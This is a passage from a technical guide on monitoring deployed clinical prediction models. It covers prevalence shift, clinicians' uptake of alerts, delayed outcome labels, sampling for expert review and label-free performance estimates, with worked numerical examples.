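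The method assumes that P(X|y) has not changed. In the example, X-rays of patients with pneumonia must look the same as they did in August, and so must X-rays of patients without it. Sensitivity and the false positive rate then stay the same. Lipton and colleagues call this assumption strong but reasonable for diagnosis, where the disease causes the findings.

The assumption that P(X|y) stays fixed suits forecasts less well. Age and existing illness contribute to death, so if a clinic starts to see older patients, both those who die and those who survive will be older than before. It may then be more reasonable to assume that P(y|X) has stayed fixed. If it has, and the model is well calibrated, the new death rate is the average predicted risk.

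The two assumptions can give very different estimates of the death rate. In the Penn example, the model flagged 2% of patients, and 4.4% of all patients died. If the flagged share rises to 3% and the death rates among flagged and unflagged patients stay at 51.3% and 3.4%, the overall death rate rises to 4.8%. If sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same instead, the overall death rate doubles to 8.8%. The flagged share is 3% in both cases, so one cannot tell from it which estimate is right. The second estimate is also imprecise, with a sampling error of about 2.4 percentage points for 1,000 patients, because the model flags few of the patients who die.

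An equipment change can break both assumptions. For example, an AI might flag 90% of women with breast cancer and 10% of the rest. If a scanner update raises the share of women it flags to 30%, the formula gives a cancer rate of 25%, whereas screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of women in the Scottish data. Newer estimators do not remove this weakness. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) describes an estimator that outperformed a standard method on handwritten digits and small photographs but still assumes that P(X|y) is fixed.

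Misidentifying why the distribution of predictions changed can lead a team to correct the predictions in the wrong direction. When an outcome becomes more common and P(X|y) stays fixed, the model underestimates risk, so its predictions should go up. Dolin and colleagues describe adjusting them by the ratio of new to old prevalence. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of recalibration on medical image tasks and found that it reduced the average penalty for errors by 25%. The tests used the true prevalence or a slightly altered version of it, so the benefit depends on a good estimate.

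When a new scanner inflates a model's scores, they should be lowered. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this without labels, by matching the new distribution of scores to the old one. For example, a score at the 90th percentile on the new scanner takes the value of the 90th percentile on the old one. On one unfamiliar mammography scanner, this raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.30 to 0.65. About 250 cases were enough for the adjustment. But the method returns the alert rate to roughly its old level whatever caused the change, so it would hide a real increase in cancer. The paper advises against automatic correction when the cause is unknown.

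For images, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) developed a program to distinguish changes in disease prevalence from changes in the images themselves, such as those caused by a different scanner. The program estimates the new prevalence from the model's predictions, then resamples the old images to match it. If the old and new images still differ, something other than prevalence has changed. With 500 images, the program correctly identified 85% of the simulated prevalence shifts and 89% of the scanner shifts. It does not identify concept drift, so a team that suspects the disease itself has changed still has to wait for labels.

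## Changes in clinicians' use of the model

A model can keep making accurate predictions long after clinicians have stopped reading them. The hospital's logs of who saw an alert and what they did next can show this within days, but charts of features, predictions or AUC will not. In *Dashboarding to Monitor Machine-Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Interventions*, Hekman, Barton and colleagues (2024) describe a dashboard built to track clinicians' use of a model. They point out that most monitoring focuses on the accuracy of a model's output, although better care also depends on care teams acting on it.

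A fall in clinicians' recorded use of the model may mean that the model has got worse, but it may also mean that somebody redesigned a screen, a new group of doctors started, or the hospital changed how it counts alerts.

### Six measures and their denominators

Published accounts use words such as "acceptance" loosely, so a monitoring plan should state what each rate counts and what it divides by. One workable set of definitions is:

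| Measure | What the team counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Alerts that appeared on a responsible clinician's screen | Predictions above the cut-off |
| Opening | Alerts that a clinician opened | Alerts that appeared |
| Acceptance | Alerts whose recommendation a clinician agreed to follow | Alerts that a clinician answered |
| Override | Alerts that a clinician rejected or dismissed | Alerts that a clinician answered |
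| Completion | Patients who received the recommended action within a set time | Flagged patients |
| Time to response | Time from the alert's appearance to the first answer | Alerts that appeared, including those nobody answered |

Suppose 200 alerts appear in a month and clinicians answer 120 of them, accepting 72. Acceptance is 60% of answered alerts but 36% of all alerts. If an analyst switched from the first denominator to the second, acceptance would seem to drop by 24 percentage points.

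Unanswered alerts also distort average response times. Suppose clinicians answer 40 of 100 alerts within ten minutes and another 20 after two hours, and ignore the rest. If they later ignore those 20 as well, the average response time falls sharply and the tool appears to have improved. A team can avoid this by reporting the percentage of all alerts answered within ten minutes and within a day. In this example, the first stays at 40% and the second drops from 60% to 40%.

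The acceptance rate also depends on how acceptance is defined. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested monitoring software for chest X-ray AI at two NHS trusts, where readers could accept the AI's output only if they agreed with every finding. If readers agreed with each finding 95% of the time, independently of the others, they would accept 77% of outputs with five findings but only 60% of outputs with ten. An update that made the AI report more findings could therefore lower the acceptance rate without making any single finding less reliable.

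### Rates that change when clinicians do not

*Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025) describes the steps between prediction and care for Stanford's model, which went live in May 2025. Staff ask flagged patients about symptoms, online or at a visit, and the primary care doctor gets a notification only if the patient has symptoms. The doctor can then refer the patient to a vascular clinic for a test that compares blood flow in the legs and arms.

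Suppose the hospital lowers the model's cut-off and flags twice as many patients, and that the newly flagged patients have symptoms less often:

| | Old cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Doctors' notifications | 100 | 140 |
| Referrals | 60 | 84 |
| Patients tested | 45 | 63 |
| Tests per flagged patient | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| Referrals per notification | 60% | 60% |

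The share of flagged patients who complete the test has fallen by nearly a third, but doctors refer the same share of the patients they hear about, and 18 more patients receive the test. A trigger based on tests per flagged patient would fire because of the hospital's own decision.

Repeated alerts cause a similar problem for models that score patients many times during a stay. In the hospital data analyzed in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours were high enough to trigger an alert, compared with 1.7–2.9% later. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) also found a peak just after admission at every site, and calculated that silencing repeats for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts. If 100 patients generate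 400 alerts and clinicians respond once for each of 60 patients, the response rate is 15% per alert but 60% per patient. If silencing cuts the alerts to 150, the rate per alert rises to 40%, although clinicians still respond for the same 60 patients.

Overall rates also depend on who receives the alerts. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* (2020) describes rule-based palliative care alerts in emergency departments. For patients with an advance care planning document, a palliative care or social work consultation followed 52% of the 21 alerts to nurses and 38% of the 106 alerts to emergency providers. The overall rate was 40%, but it would have been 45% if each group had received half of the alerts and responded at the same rate as before. The nurses' figure is based on only 11 consultations, so the two groups may not really differ, but a team should still break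 uptake down by role before comparing months.

### The argument for retiring a little-used model

A model helps patients only through the actions that clinicians take because of it. If clinicians rarely act on its alerts, few patients can benefit, but each alert still takes up somebody's attention. By this argument, the hospital should then switch the model off.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. This low rate does not establish any of the three premises of the argument for retiring the model, even though it looks like a candidate: that the model helps patients only through the actions it prompts, that it prompts few actions, and that its alerts burden staff.

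The first is sound if "actions" includes more than clicks. Stanford's deterioration model flags a declining patient to both physicians and nurses, and *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* (Armitage, 2024) presents it mainly as a way to bring the two together. Similarly, Stanford Medicine's *HIMSS Davies Award Case Study* (2023) describes the role of its advance care planning model as getting physicians and other staff to reassess the care plan together, not necessarily giving clinicians new information. A doctor and a nurse can have that conversation without responding to the alert, so clicks alone would not capture it.

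Without some check, though, a hospital could defend any unused model by citing unrecorded conversations. For the deterioration model, an obvious check is the number of unplanned transfers to intensive care, which Stanford Medicine (2023) set out to reduce. The hospital can count these transfers without relying on click records.

The percentage of alerts that clinicians act on does not show how many of those actions would have happened anyway. In the Penn trial of mortality predictions and prompts, the prompts made serious illness conversations about four times as common, even though most high-risk encounters still had none. A palliative care alert followed by a consultation 40% of the time could do less good than those prompts if most of the patients would have had the consultation without it.

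A hospital that can't run a randomized trial may still be able to estimate an alert's effect from patients near the model's cut-off. *Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2023) is the protocol for a study of a model that flags older patients at risk of falls. The protocol specifies a regression discontinuity design, which in effect compares patients just above the cut-off with those just below it. These patients have almost the same risk, so a jump in completed referrals at the cut-off is probably due to the alert.

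Comparing patients by whether their doctors used the model is much weaker evidence. At three hospitals described in *Design and Implementation of a Comprehensive AI Dashboard for Real-Time Prediction* (2022), emergency physicians could click a button to see a prediction, and patients whose doctors clicked seemed to have better outcomes. But the doctors chose when to click, and they may have clicked more often for patients who were stable enough to allow time for it.

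It also matters which alerts clinicians act on. The sepsis model in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* had a sensitivity of 62% and a PPV of 14.5% at its chosen cut-off. In 1,000 hospital stays, 33 of them involving sepsis, it would flag about 140 stays, including 20 of those with sepsis. Suppose clinicians responded to 13% of the flagged stays, the rate at which staff acknowledged Epic's alerts. If they responded at random, they would reach about 8% of the patients with sepsis. If they could pick out the true alerts, they would reach about 55%, close to the 62% they would reach by responding to every alert. The same low response rate could therefore occur because the tool is nearly useless or because clinicians are good at screening its alerts.

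The amount of attention a prediction demands from clinicians, the third premise, depends on how the hospital displays it. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, the most common alerts are pop-ups that clinicians must acknowledge before continuing. These can prompt quick action, but they interrupt work and can cause alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because there are too many alerts. A score on a dashboard doesn't interrupt work, but clinicians are less likely to notice it.

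Sepsis pop-ups probably do burden clinicians. Many of the trainee doctors in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) found the alerts disruptive and unhelpful. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (2025), a review of health professionals' views, lists frequent false alarms and low perceived precision among the reasons for poor acceptance. It also found that clinicians valued predictions more when the alert came with a specific intervention.

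Even if all three premises hold, they do not justify retiring the model if the hospital can cheaply get clinicians to use it more. *Standard vs. enhanced implementation strategies to increase adoption* (2025), a cluster randomized trial in the US Veterans Health Administration, concluded that adapting the design, educating staff and providing facilitation increased adoption of an alert tool for drug-resistant organisms. Higher adoption does not guarantee better care, and the trial team left the effects on infection control and patients for later work.

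Getting clinicians to respond to more alerts is worthwhile only if the alerts are accurate enough to act on. *AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a heart failure readmission model that had an acceptable AUC but was wrong about most of the patients it flagged. If only one or two of ten flagged patients return to hospital, staff soon learn to ignore the alerts. More staff training might get them to accept more alerts, but most of the extra effort would go to patients who were not going to be readmitted. The case for retiring a model is therefore strongest when it interrupts clinicians, has no measurable effect on care, and would still have none if they followed it more closely.

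### Finding the cause of a fall

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends that senior clinicians and safety teams look for clusters of overrides and then consider several causes, including drift, mismatched data, a confusing interface, heavy workload and poor training. Each cause should leave other traces in the hospital's records:

| Possible cause | What else the team would expect to find |
|---|---|
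| Less accurate predictions | A lower PPV, with overrides concentrated in particular kinds of patients |
| Alert fatigue | Lower response to other alerts too, especially on busy shifts |
| Staff turnover | New clinicians respond less often, while long-serving ones respond as before |
| A changed screen | A sudden drop in exposure or opening after an update, with acceptance of opened alerts unchanged |
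| Clinicians have learned the pattern | Fewer opened alerts, but just as many patients receiving the recommended action |

The last cause is good for patients. After a year of alerts, doctors may have learned which patients need a palliative care consultation and order it before the alert appears. This would be classed as failure if the trigger were based on how often doctors open alerts, but not if it were based on how often consultations are completed. The hospital could still switch the alert off, but it should keep checking whether consultations are completed, because new doctors will not have learned from a year of alerts.

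Several causes can also act together. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes the low response to Epic's sepsis alerts to fatigue and workflow as much as to the model. It also describes a fault that PPV alone would not reveal. The model's reported success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when evaluators used only data from before a clinician ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent success came from signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. A doctor who has just ordered the culture has little reason to respond even to a correct alert.

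Asking clinicians why they reject an alert can help if the form offers the right choices. In FAMOS, readers who rejected an output had to choose between incorrect input data, incorrect results and a poor-quality result, all of which are faults in the AI or its data. A form for a hospital ward would also need options such as "already treated" and "not my patient", because otherwise a workflow problem could be mistaken for a fall in accuracy.

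### How large a fall chance can produce

Suppose clinicians answer 200 alerts a month and accept 60% of them. The standard error of that acceptance rate would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, if the answers were independent. They are not, because some clinicians accept nearly every alert and others almost none.

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this clustering. It is 0 if all clinicians have the same tendency to accept and 1 if each one always gives the same answer. With *n* alerts spread evenly over clinicians who answer *m* each, and an acceptance rate of *p*, the sampling error is:

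SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × √[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

For 20 clinicians with ten alerts each and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the second factor is √2.8, or 1.67, and the sampling error rises to 5.8 points. The 200 alerts contain as much information as 71 independent ones. If five of the clinicians receive 80% of the alerts, the error is about 8.5 points, because the monthly rate then depends mostly on their habits.

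These larger errors apply when different clinicians answer the alerts each month, as can happen when trainee doctors rotate between departments. If the same 20 clinicians answer ten alerts each every month, their personal habits affect every month equally, and each month's error for comparison with another month is only 3.1 points. A fall in acceptance from 60% to 50% would then be 2.3 times the sampling error of the difference between the two months, which is fairly strong evidence of a real change. If the second month's clinicians were all new, the same fall would be only 1.2 times the sampling error and could easily be due to chance. A team can get the more precise comparison by including only clinicians who worked in both months.

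An intraclass correlation of 0.2 may be somewhat high. The differences between readers at one FAMOS trust imply a value of about 0.03, which would make the error 3.9 points. But that estimate comes from only four readers, and its confidence interval extends to about 0.14. Clinicians on a busy ward may also differ more from one another than people reviewing X-rays for a study, so a hospital should estimate the value from its own logs.

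If Stanford's limit of one standard deviation were based on the variation across individual alerts, the acceptance rate would have to fall from 60% to 11% before anyone reviewed the model.

### When agreement rises

Rising acceptance may mean that clinicians have found the model reliable, or that they have stopped checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output over one's own judgement. FAMOS looked for signs of it by asking four readers at each trust to review 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months.

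At the first trust, experienced reporting radiographers worked in dedicated sessions, and their agreement with the AI stayed close to its starting level of 72%. At the second, senior trainee radiologists did the reviews around their clinical duties and on-call work. Their fitted agreement rate rose from 70% to just over 80% (P = 0.02).

This is weak evidence of a general trend. One of the four trainees agreed with the AI more over time, another agreed less, and no reader crossed the limits on a cumulative sum chart. The statistical model gave readers different starting levels but the same rate of change, so little can be inferred from the P value about how other readers would behave. The readers also had no confirmed diagnoses to compare with their answers, and the study's design cannot separate automation bias from justified trust, a limitation acknowledged in the article.

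If a team knows how often the model is right, it can calculate the minimum number of errors clinicians are accepting. Suppose the model is right in 80% of cases and clinicians accept 90% of its outputs. Even if they accept every correct output, they are also accepting at least half of the wrong ones. If they accept only 70%, they could be catching every error or hardly any. To find out, the hospital could ask a second clinician to assess a sample of accepted cases without seeing the model's output.

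With a risk model, the more serious over-reliance may involve patients the model never flags. Doctors who trust a mortality model might stop raising end-of-life wishes with unflagged patients, even though the Penn version with a cut-off of 27% missed about three quarters of deaths. None of the six measures would detect this change, because they all start from flagged patients. The team should also track how often unflagged patients receive the recommended action.

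### Monitoring use at Stanford and Vanderbilt

Stanford's newer framework covers uptake as well as technical signals. Keyes and colleagues organize it around three principles: system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity covers whether the software runs, including uptime, errors and the unintended effects of changes to other hospital systems. Performance covers whether the system stays accurate as health care practice and the input data change. Impact covers whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. The framework applies to both traditional prediction models and generative AI, and it supports decisions about which systems to update, modify or decommission.

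A team could investigate a fall in uptake in the same order. It would first check that the alerts still reach clinicians, since a broken link to the record system can make it look as if clinicians are ignoring them. It would next check whether the predictions have become less accurate, and then whether clinicians still find the alert worthwhile. Keyes and colleagues warn that monitoring is costly for hospitals with few resources, and that people within one hospital may define success differently. For the arterial disease model, a vascular clinic might welcome more referrals while primary care doctors worry about the time they take.

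Two companies give second-hand examples of the framework in use. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* reports that a review of the arterial disease model found process measures below their required levels, and that after Stanford changed the workflow, more patients had the diagnostic workup. A review of an AI screen for hospital patients who might benefit from hospice care reportedly led the hospital to expand the screen's use after a pilot. Censinet adds that Stanford sorts clinicians' responses to the hospice screen into categories, and tracks acceptance and overrides for a model that predicts low-value laboratory tests. If the account of the arterial disease model is right, Stanford responded to low uptake by fixing the workflow around the model rather than retiring it.

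To learn what staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would need from a monitoring system, Salwei, Davis and colleagues held nine design sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical experts, then interviewed eight people about a working prototype (*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, 2025). Users needed a dashboard of performance across models, short, expandable summaries, and a separate page for each model. One challenge was supporting people in different parts of the organization who have to respond to the same failing model.

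The resulting system, VAMOS, also monitors how clinicians respond to the model. In Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* (2026), project leader Peter Embi describes a dashboard with set bounds for measures including accuracy, drift, fairness and responsiveness to alerts. The system also collects user feedback. Possible actions range from investigating the cause of a problem to pausing the model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of studies on deployed clinical AI, found that hospitals could act on monitoring more easily when they had linked it to specific corrective steps and to people who could interpret the results.

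The people who monitor clinicians' use of the model need to come from more than one department. A ward manager may be the first to notice that nurses are dismissing an alert, but the cause may be a software update that only the IT department knows about. According to IHI, some organizations now make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model.

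## Outcome labels that arrive late

A fall in uptake shows up in the hospital's logs within days, but a fall in the accuracy of six-month mortality predictions takes more than six months to show up in the labels. Clinicians keep receiving alerts in the meantime. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for labels the blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last years for some clinical outcomes.

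### Four causes of delay

Labels can be slow for four reasons, and what helps with one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | Example | What shortens the wait |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome takes time to occur | Death within six months | Only a different, earlier outcome |
| The outcome reaches the record late | A death at home, or a diagnosis code entered after discharge | A faster data feed, or staff who check charts |
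| The outcome is rare | About 34 positive blood cultures a month in Amsterdam | More patients, for example from other hospitals |
| An expert has to judge each case | A haemorrhage that software missed on a head CT scan | More reviewers, or a smaller, well-chosen sample |

The first three problems can affect a mortality model at once. If the model issues 60 alerts a month, about 360 alerts will lack a six-month label at any given time, however quickly the hospital learns of each death.

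The main difficulty with expert review is the number of cases. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues evaluated commercial software that detects bleeding inside the skull. Over six months, it flagged 13,569 of 332,809 head CT scans from 37 US radiology practices. Reviewers could calculate the PPV from the flagged scans alone, but to measure sensitivity they would also have to check the other 319,240 for missed haemorrhages. At one minute per scan, that would take more than 5,300 hours.

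### Why the first labels are misleading

Suppose a mortality model flags 60 patients, 24 of whom will die within six months, at an even rate. After three months, 12 have died. The hospital knows those 12 alerts were right, but it can't label the other 48 yet because a patient counts as a survivor only after the full six months. The team would get a PPV of 100% if it used only the 12 labeled alerts, or 20% if it counted everyone still alive as a false alarm. The true PPV is 40%.

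The second mistake is easy to make in a dashboard that covers the past six months of alerts. Those patients have had, on average, half of their follow-up, so a stable model with a PPV of 40% would again appear to have a PPV of 20%. A trigger that compared this figure with a fully labelled baseline would fire even though the model had not changed.

Laboratories usually report a positive blood culture as soon as bacteria grow but wait several days before calling one negative, so the first results overstate how common infection is. Stanford's plan for the arterial disease model calls for measuring sensitivity among patients diagnosed soon after the prediction. Those patients probably had the most obvious disease, so the model may catch a larger share of them than of patients diagnosed later in the year.

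*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes between labels that come late and labels that never come. It also distinguishes between reviewing cases at random and reviewing them based on the model's prediction. For instance, if radiologists check only the scans that the software flags, they cannot measure its sensitivity, however long they wait.

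Whether a team can correct the bias depends on why the labels are missing. If older patients' labels arrive sooner, the team can give their records less weight. That doesn't work for early deaths, because the outcome itself determines when the label arrives. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

The simplest solution is to give every patient the same follow-up. The team groups patients by the date of the prediction, waits 180 days plus an allowance for late records, and then labels the whole group at once. The allowance is needed because a PPV of 40% will look like 36% if a tenth of the deaths have not reached the record when the team counts them. Payment companies also commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model, according to Solozobov. The drawback of waiting is that the newest point on the chart always describes predictions made more than six months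 ago.

Survival analysis can use incomplete follow-up without this bias because it calculates the risk of death month by month among the patients observed for that long. It gives early information about deaths in the first few months, but it can't show whether deaths in the sixth month have changed until some patients have reached that month.

### How long a fall in PPV takes to detect

Suppose the mortality model's PPV falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The number of labelled alerts needed to detect the fall is approximately:

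*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₀ is the old PPV and *p*₁ the new one. The value 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is 142 alerts.

At 60 alerts a month, the model takes 2.4 months to issue them, and the last patient then needs six months of follow-up, so the evidence is complete about 8.4 months after the change. By then the model has issued about 500 alerts, of which about 350 were false, 50 more than at the old PPV.

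| PPV falls from 0.40 to | Labelled alerts needed | Months until the evidence is complete | Alerts issued by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 583 | 15.7 | 943 |
| 0.30 | 142 | 8.4 | 502 |
| 0.20 | 33 | 6.5 | 393 |

Most of the wait to detect a small failure is the time needed to collect enough alerts, whereas nearly all of the wait for a large one is follow-up. Pooling data with a second hospital of the same size would therefore save about five months in the first row but only a week or so in the last.

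These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that PPV fell all at once on a known date, death records arrive immediately, acting on the alerts does not change who dies, and the old PPV is known exactly. If the team has to estimate the old PPV from an equal number of earlier alerts, it needs about 280 alerts in each period, and the wait grows to 10.7 months.

Establishing a baseline for a new model requires the same wait. At the Hospital for Sick Children, each model first goes through a silent trial, in which it makes predictions that clinicians don't see. Yan and colleagues note that the trial's length depends on how common the outcome is and on the length of the prediction window. Estimating a PPV of 0.40 to within eight percentage points takes 144 alerts, so a silent trial of this mortality model would also last about 8.4 months.

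### A simulated change that only labels could reveal

A harmful change can leave label-free signals unaffected, so a hospital cannot rely on them alone during those months. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated such a change in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*. They trained a model on a survey of mental health among technology workers to predict, from 22 other answers, whether a respondent had sought treatment. They then fitted regression equations that predict each answer from the answers that influence it, and used the equations to generate new respondents.

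In their scenario, people report as often as before that their mental health interferes with their work, but they become less likely to seek professional help for it. The team weakened the link between interference and seeking help in 20 steps, to half its original strength. This is pure concept drift, because the distribution of the inputs stays the same. The model's precision (PPV) fell from 0.78 to 0.69. It dropped below the team's minimum of 0.70 when the link was about 35% weaker, although that point ranged from 21% to 44% across repeated simulations.

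None of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests found no change in the answers about work interference, and a check for unusual combinations of answers never raised an alarm. The largest Jensen–Shannon divergence across the 22 features exceeded its limit of 0.1 in 14 of the 21 samples, but the first of these alarms came when the link was only 5% weaker and precision was still 0.78. Lafrance and colleagues attribute the alarms to sampling noise. No input had drifted, and a monitor that raises false alarms this often is of little use.

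The team also tested a label-based alarm that fired when precision fell more than five percentage points below its starting value. The simulation assumed 300 new people a day, so it covered about 35 days.

| Label delay | First alarm | Alarm at every step from |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 10 | Day 17 |
| One week | Day 17 | Day 23 |
| One month | None | – |
| One year | None | – |

The alarm did not go off at the longer delays only because the simulation ended too soon. The same fall in precision would have triggered it at about day 40 with a one-month delay and day 375 with a one-year delay. The alarm on day 10 may also have been partly due to chance, since each step's precision had a sampling error of nearly three percentage points and precision recovered to 0.75 at the next step.

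Lafrance and colleagues deliberately kept the inputs unchanged, so their result shows that label-free monitors can miss concept drift, but not how often they miss it in practice. Their data came from survey respondents rather than patients, and their equations allow only simple relations between answers. Solozobov found the same problem in about 590,000 payment transactions with artificial drift. A combination of label-free signals detected input drift in every period tested, from 30 to 180 days, but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged.

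### Substitute labels

One remedy is to use an outcome that arrives sooner. Dolin and colleagues give the example of using 30-day readmission instead of 90-day readmission, and also mention billing codes and laboratory results. They warn that such substitutes can add noise or become less reliable over time.

An earlier outcome is also rarer, which can cancel out the time it saves. Suppose again that deaths are spread evenly over the six months and that early and late deaths fall in the same proportion when the mortality model's PPV drops from 0.40 to 0.30:

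| Label | Death rate among alerted patients | Alerts needed | Months to detect, 60 alerts a month | Months to detect, 600 alerts a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 6.7% → 5.0% | 1,270 | 22.2 | 3.1 |
| Death within 90 days | 20% → 15% | 368 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| Death within 180 days | 40% → 30% | 142 | 8.4 | 6.2 |

At 60 alerts a month, the hospital would detect the fall soonest by waiting for the six-month label. The 30-day label is fastest only with many more alerts, as in a large hospital network.

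Using a substitute label also relies on a stable relation between the early outcome and the final one. If a new treatment postpones deaths from the first month to the fourth, 30-day deaths fall while six-month deaths stay the same. The model would then appear to have deteriorated when judged by the early label, even though its six-month predictions were as good as before.

A language model can extract labels for images from the reports that radiologists already write. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a system that compares these labels with an imaging AI's predictions and lets local administrators inspect the disagreements. The review notes that the labels may be wrong.

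When an outcome is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false labels than true ones. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 unflagged head scans contain a haemorrhage, and the language model wrongly labels 2% of the other reports as describing one. It would mark about 25 scans as missed haemorrhages, and about 20 of them would contain no haemorrhage. An expert can check those 25 quickly, but a dashboard that used the labels unchecked would badly underestimate sensitivity. The apparent sensitivity could also change whenever radiologists adopted a new report template or the hospital updated the language model.

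### Expert review of a chosen sample

When an expert must assign the labels, the hospital can review a sample instead of every case. Suppose an AI flags 40 of 1,000 head scans a month, and the radiologists have time to review 100. A simple random sample would contain only about four flagged scans, too few to estimate PPV. The radiologists could instead review all 40 flagged scans and a random 60 of the other 960.

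The hospital then knows the PPV for that month but has only a rough estimate of missed haemorrhages. Each of the 60 sampled unflagged scans represents 16, so one missed haemorrhage in the sample becomes an estimate of 16. If the radiologists find none, up to about 5% of unflagged scans, or nearly 50 a month, could still contain a missed haemorrhage.

Radiologists can make better use of their time by reviewing a larger share of the scans the model is least certain about. Dolin and colleagues describe ways to select these cases, since a model often performs worst on them. If 100 of the unflagged scans have scores just below the cut-off, the radiologists might review 40 of those and 20 of the remaining 860. They must then count each uncertain scan 2.5 times and each of the others 43 times. An unweighted average would make the AI look worse than it is, because the sample contains a disproportionate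 number of hard cases.

This approach assumes that most errors occur where the AI is uncertain. A haemorrhage that the AI confidently missed has only a small chance of entering the sample, and if it does, it counts as 43 missed haemorrhages. Every scan still needs some chance of selection, or the hospital could never discover such errors.

*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) combines sampling with estimation. Its method links labelled cases from the training period to newer, unlabelled cases in small steps. It then estimates current performance and selects for labelling the cases that would most reduce the uncertainty. The method is designed for gradual shifts, so an abrupt change such as a scanner update could break the links.

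Expert review cannot shorten the wait for a label that depends on a future event. A doctor can judge today whether a patient would benefit from a conversation about end-of-life wishes, but has to wait to find out whether that patient will be alive in six months.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

If a model is well calibrated, its predictions already contain an estimate of its accuracy. *Confidence-based performance estimation* adds them up. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the arithmetic, which works the same way for patients:

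expected true positives = sum of the predicted risks of alerted patients

expected false negatives = sum of the predicted risks of all other patients

Suppose the model alerts clinicians to four patients with predicted risks of 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.50. The expected number of true positives is 1.6, so the expected PPV is 40%. The hospital can calculate this on the day of the predictions.

The PPV estimate is only as accurate as the model's calibration. If a new drug reduces every patient's risk of death by a quarter and the model doesn't account for it, true PPV falls from 40% to 30% while the estimate stays at 40%. The hospital would miss the change it most needed to detect. Solozobov calls this problem circular, because concept drift damages the calibration that the estimate depends on.

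Importance weighting uses old labels, so it does not need calibrated predictions. Suppose the model's PPV used to be 50% among alerted patients over 80 and 37.5% among younger ones. If the share of alerts for patients over 80 rises from 20% to 40%, the expected overall PPV rises from 40% to 42.5%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that this method, like most performance estimation without labels, assumes that P(y|X) has not changed. Importance weighting can correct for a different mix of patients, but not for a new drug that changes the risk of patients with the same X.

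A broken data feed can also violate this assumption. If albumin results stop reaching the model, the old calibration and the old labels for patients without a result no longer apply.

### Disagreement with other models

Another way to look for errors is to compare the model with others that do the same task. If they were equally accurate on past patients but disagree on new ones, at least some of them must now be wrong.

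Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this principle. D3M generates many slightly different versions of a neural network's last layer and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the original model. It repeats this on samples of patients from the training period to learn how much disagreement is normal. It raises an alarm if new patients produce more disagreement than, for example, 95% of those samples.

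The team tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days among general medical inpatients. The model was trained on data from before 2018. Its performance barely fell in later half-year periods, and D3M gave few false alarms in those periods. When the team trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, performance fell clearly and D3M detected the problem. D3M was less dependable with small samples. On a separate heart disease dataset, it detected an average of 69% of failures with samples of 50 patients, but the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points.

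Nguyen and colleagues prove that disagreement tracks falling accuracy, but they assume that the same inputs still have the same correct answer. Their method, like the confidence-based estimates, can therefore miss a drop in accuracy caused by a change in the correct answers.

In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) at Stanford trained five neural networks to detect haemorrhages and compared their answers with those of a commercial detector on 2,919 head CT studies. The team used disagreement to judge individual scans. The method needs no access to the detector's internal workings, which vendors rarely disclose.

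| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the detector | 1,479 | 138 | 91% |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 | 65% |

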